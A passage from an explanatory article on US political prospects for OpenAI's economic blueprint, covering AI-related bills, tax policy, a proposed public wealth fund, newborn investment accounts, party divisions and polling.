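| 32-hour week by law | Four-day-week pilots | Sanders (independent) and Takano (Democrat) |
| Tax credit for AI training | Retention credit | Gottheimer (Democrat) and Lawler (Republican) |

The only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor would lower taxes. House Republican leaders' priority for AI is instead to override state laws. Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that doing so would be "the foundation of anything we do". CNBC judged in July that AI legislation of any kind was unlikely to pass in 2026.

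The White House has been most supportive of public ownership, which Trump endorsed in June. It has been much less receptive to cash benefits. In June 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that a future in which people live on government payments instead of working was a left-wing fantasy.

Trump has moved tax policy in the opposite direction from the blueprint. His 2025 tax act made the immediate deduction permanent and left the corporate and capital gains rates alone. While Congress was writing the act, Trump said he would accept a higher income tax rate for the very rich but that Republicans should probably not raise it, and they didn't.

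The same act contains the closest thing to a Public Wealth Fund that has become law. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American citizen born from 2025 through 2028, which is invested in funds that hold a broad range of American stocks. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by the child's 18th birthday. Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, had proposed accounts for newborns years earlier, with larger deposits for poorer children.

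A small national fund might be better spent on accounts like these. The yearly payout from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic would be only $20 per American, but about $1,900 per baby if it went only to the roughly 3.6 million babies born each year. Payments to newborns would not help a claims handler who loses a job in 2027, however.

### Why taxes divide the parties more than public stakes

Axios points out that lower taxes on capital have been American conservatives' main economic goal since Ronald Reagan, because they expect the extra investment to make the economy grow faster. Most Republicans in Congress have also signed Americans for Tax Reform's pledge to oppose higher income tax rates on people or businesses. Those who signed would break the pledge if they voted for OpenAI's proposed corporate tax increase.

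The government can accept or buy a stake without breaking such a promise. Trump can present the stake as a good deal for taxpayers, and Sanders as public ownership. Their agreement depends on the company's consent. If the government takes the shares by law, as Sanders wants, the owners lose wealth just as they would under a tax, and most Republicans would object for the same reasons. Some libertarians oppose even a voluntary stake because they don't want the government to own companies.

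Democrats are less united on capital taxes than the table suggests. In 2021 and 2022, when they controlled both houses of Congress, President Biden asked them to raise the corporate rate to 28% and nearly double the top rate on capital gains, but neither increase passed. With the Senate split 50–50, one Democrat, Kyrsten Sinema, was able to block higher rates. Congress instead passed the 15% minimum tax on large companies, without any Republican votes.

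Axios says a severe shock could change this, and cites the bank rescue of 2008 and the pandemic relief of 2020. Both had bipartisan support. The Senate passed the bank rescue by 74 votes to 25 and the CARES Act, the largest pandemic relief law, by 96 to 0. The government used the bank rescue to buy stakes in banks and carmakers, which makes it a good precedent for the blueprint's fund. It used the pandemic relief to expand unemployment benefits, which makes that a good precedent for the blueprint's safety net. Both are poor precedents for the blueprint's taxes, because Congress paid for them by borrowing.

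Voters are less divided than their representatives. In an early 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of Americans said tax rates on "large businesses and corporations" should go up, and 58% said the same about rates on household income above $400,000. Republicans were split on both questions. Neither question was about AI or capital gains, so the results give only indirect support to the taxes OpenAI proposes.

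The June 2026 survey was closer to the blueprint's subject. About seven in ten people backed moving half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, perhaps partly because transferring someone else's shares sounds as if it would cost them nothing. Support might fall if pollsters told people that their own retirement accounts probably hold shares in some of the same companies.

Searchlight's polling found that job loss is Americans' biggest fear about AI. That gives politicians a reason to act on unemployment benefits before they settle who should own the AI companies.

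Sanders's bill and the others will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a tax increase before then would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.
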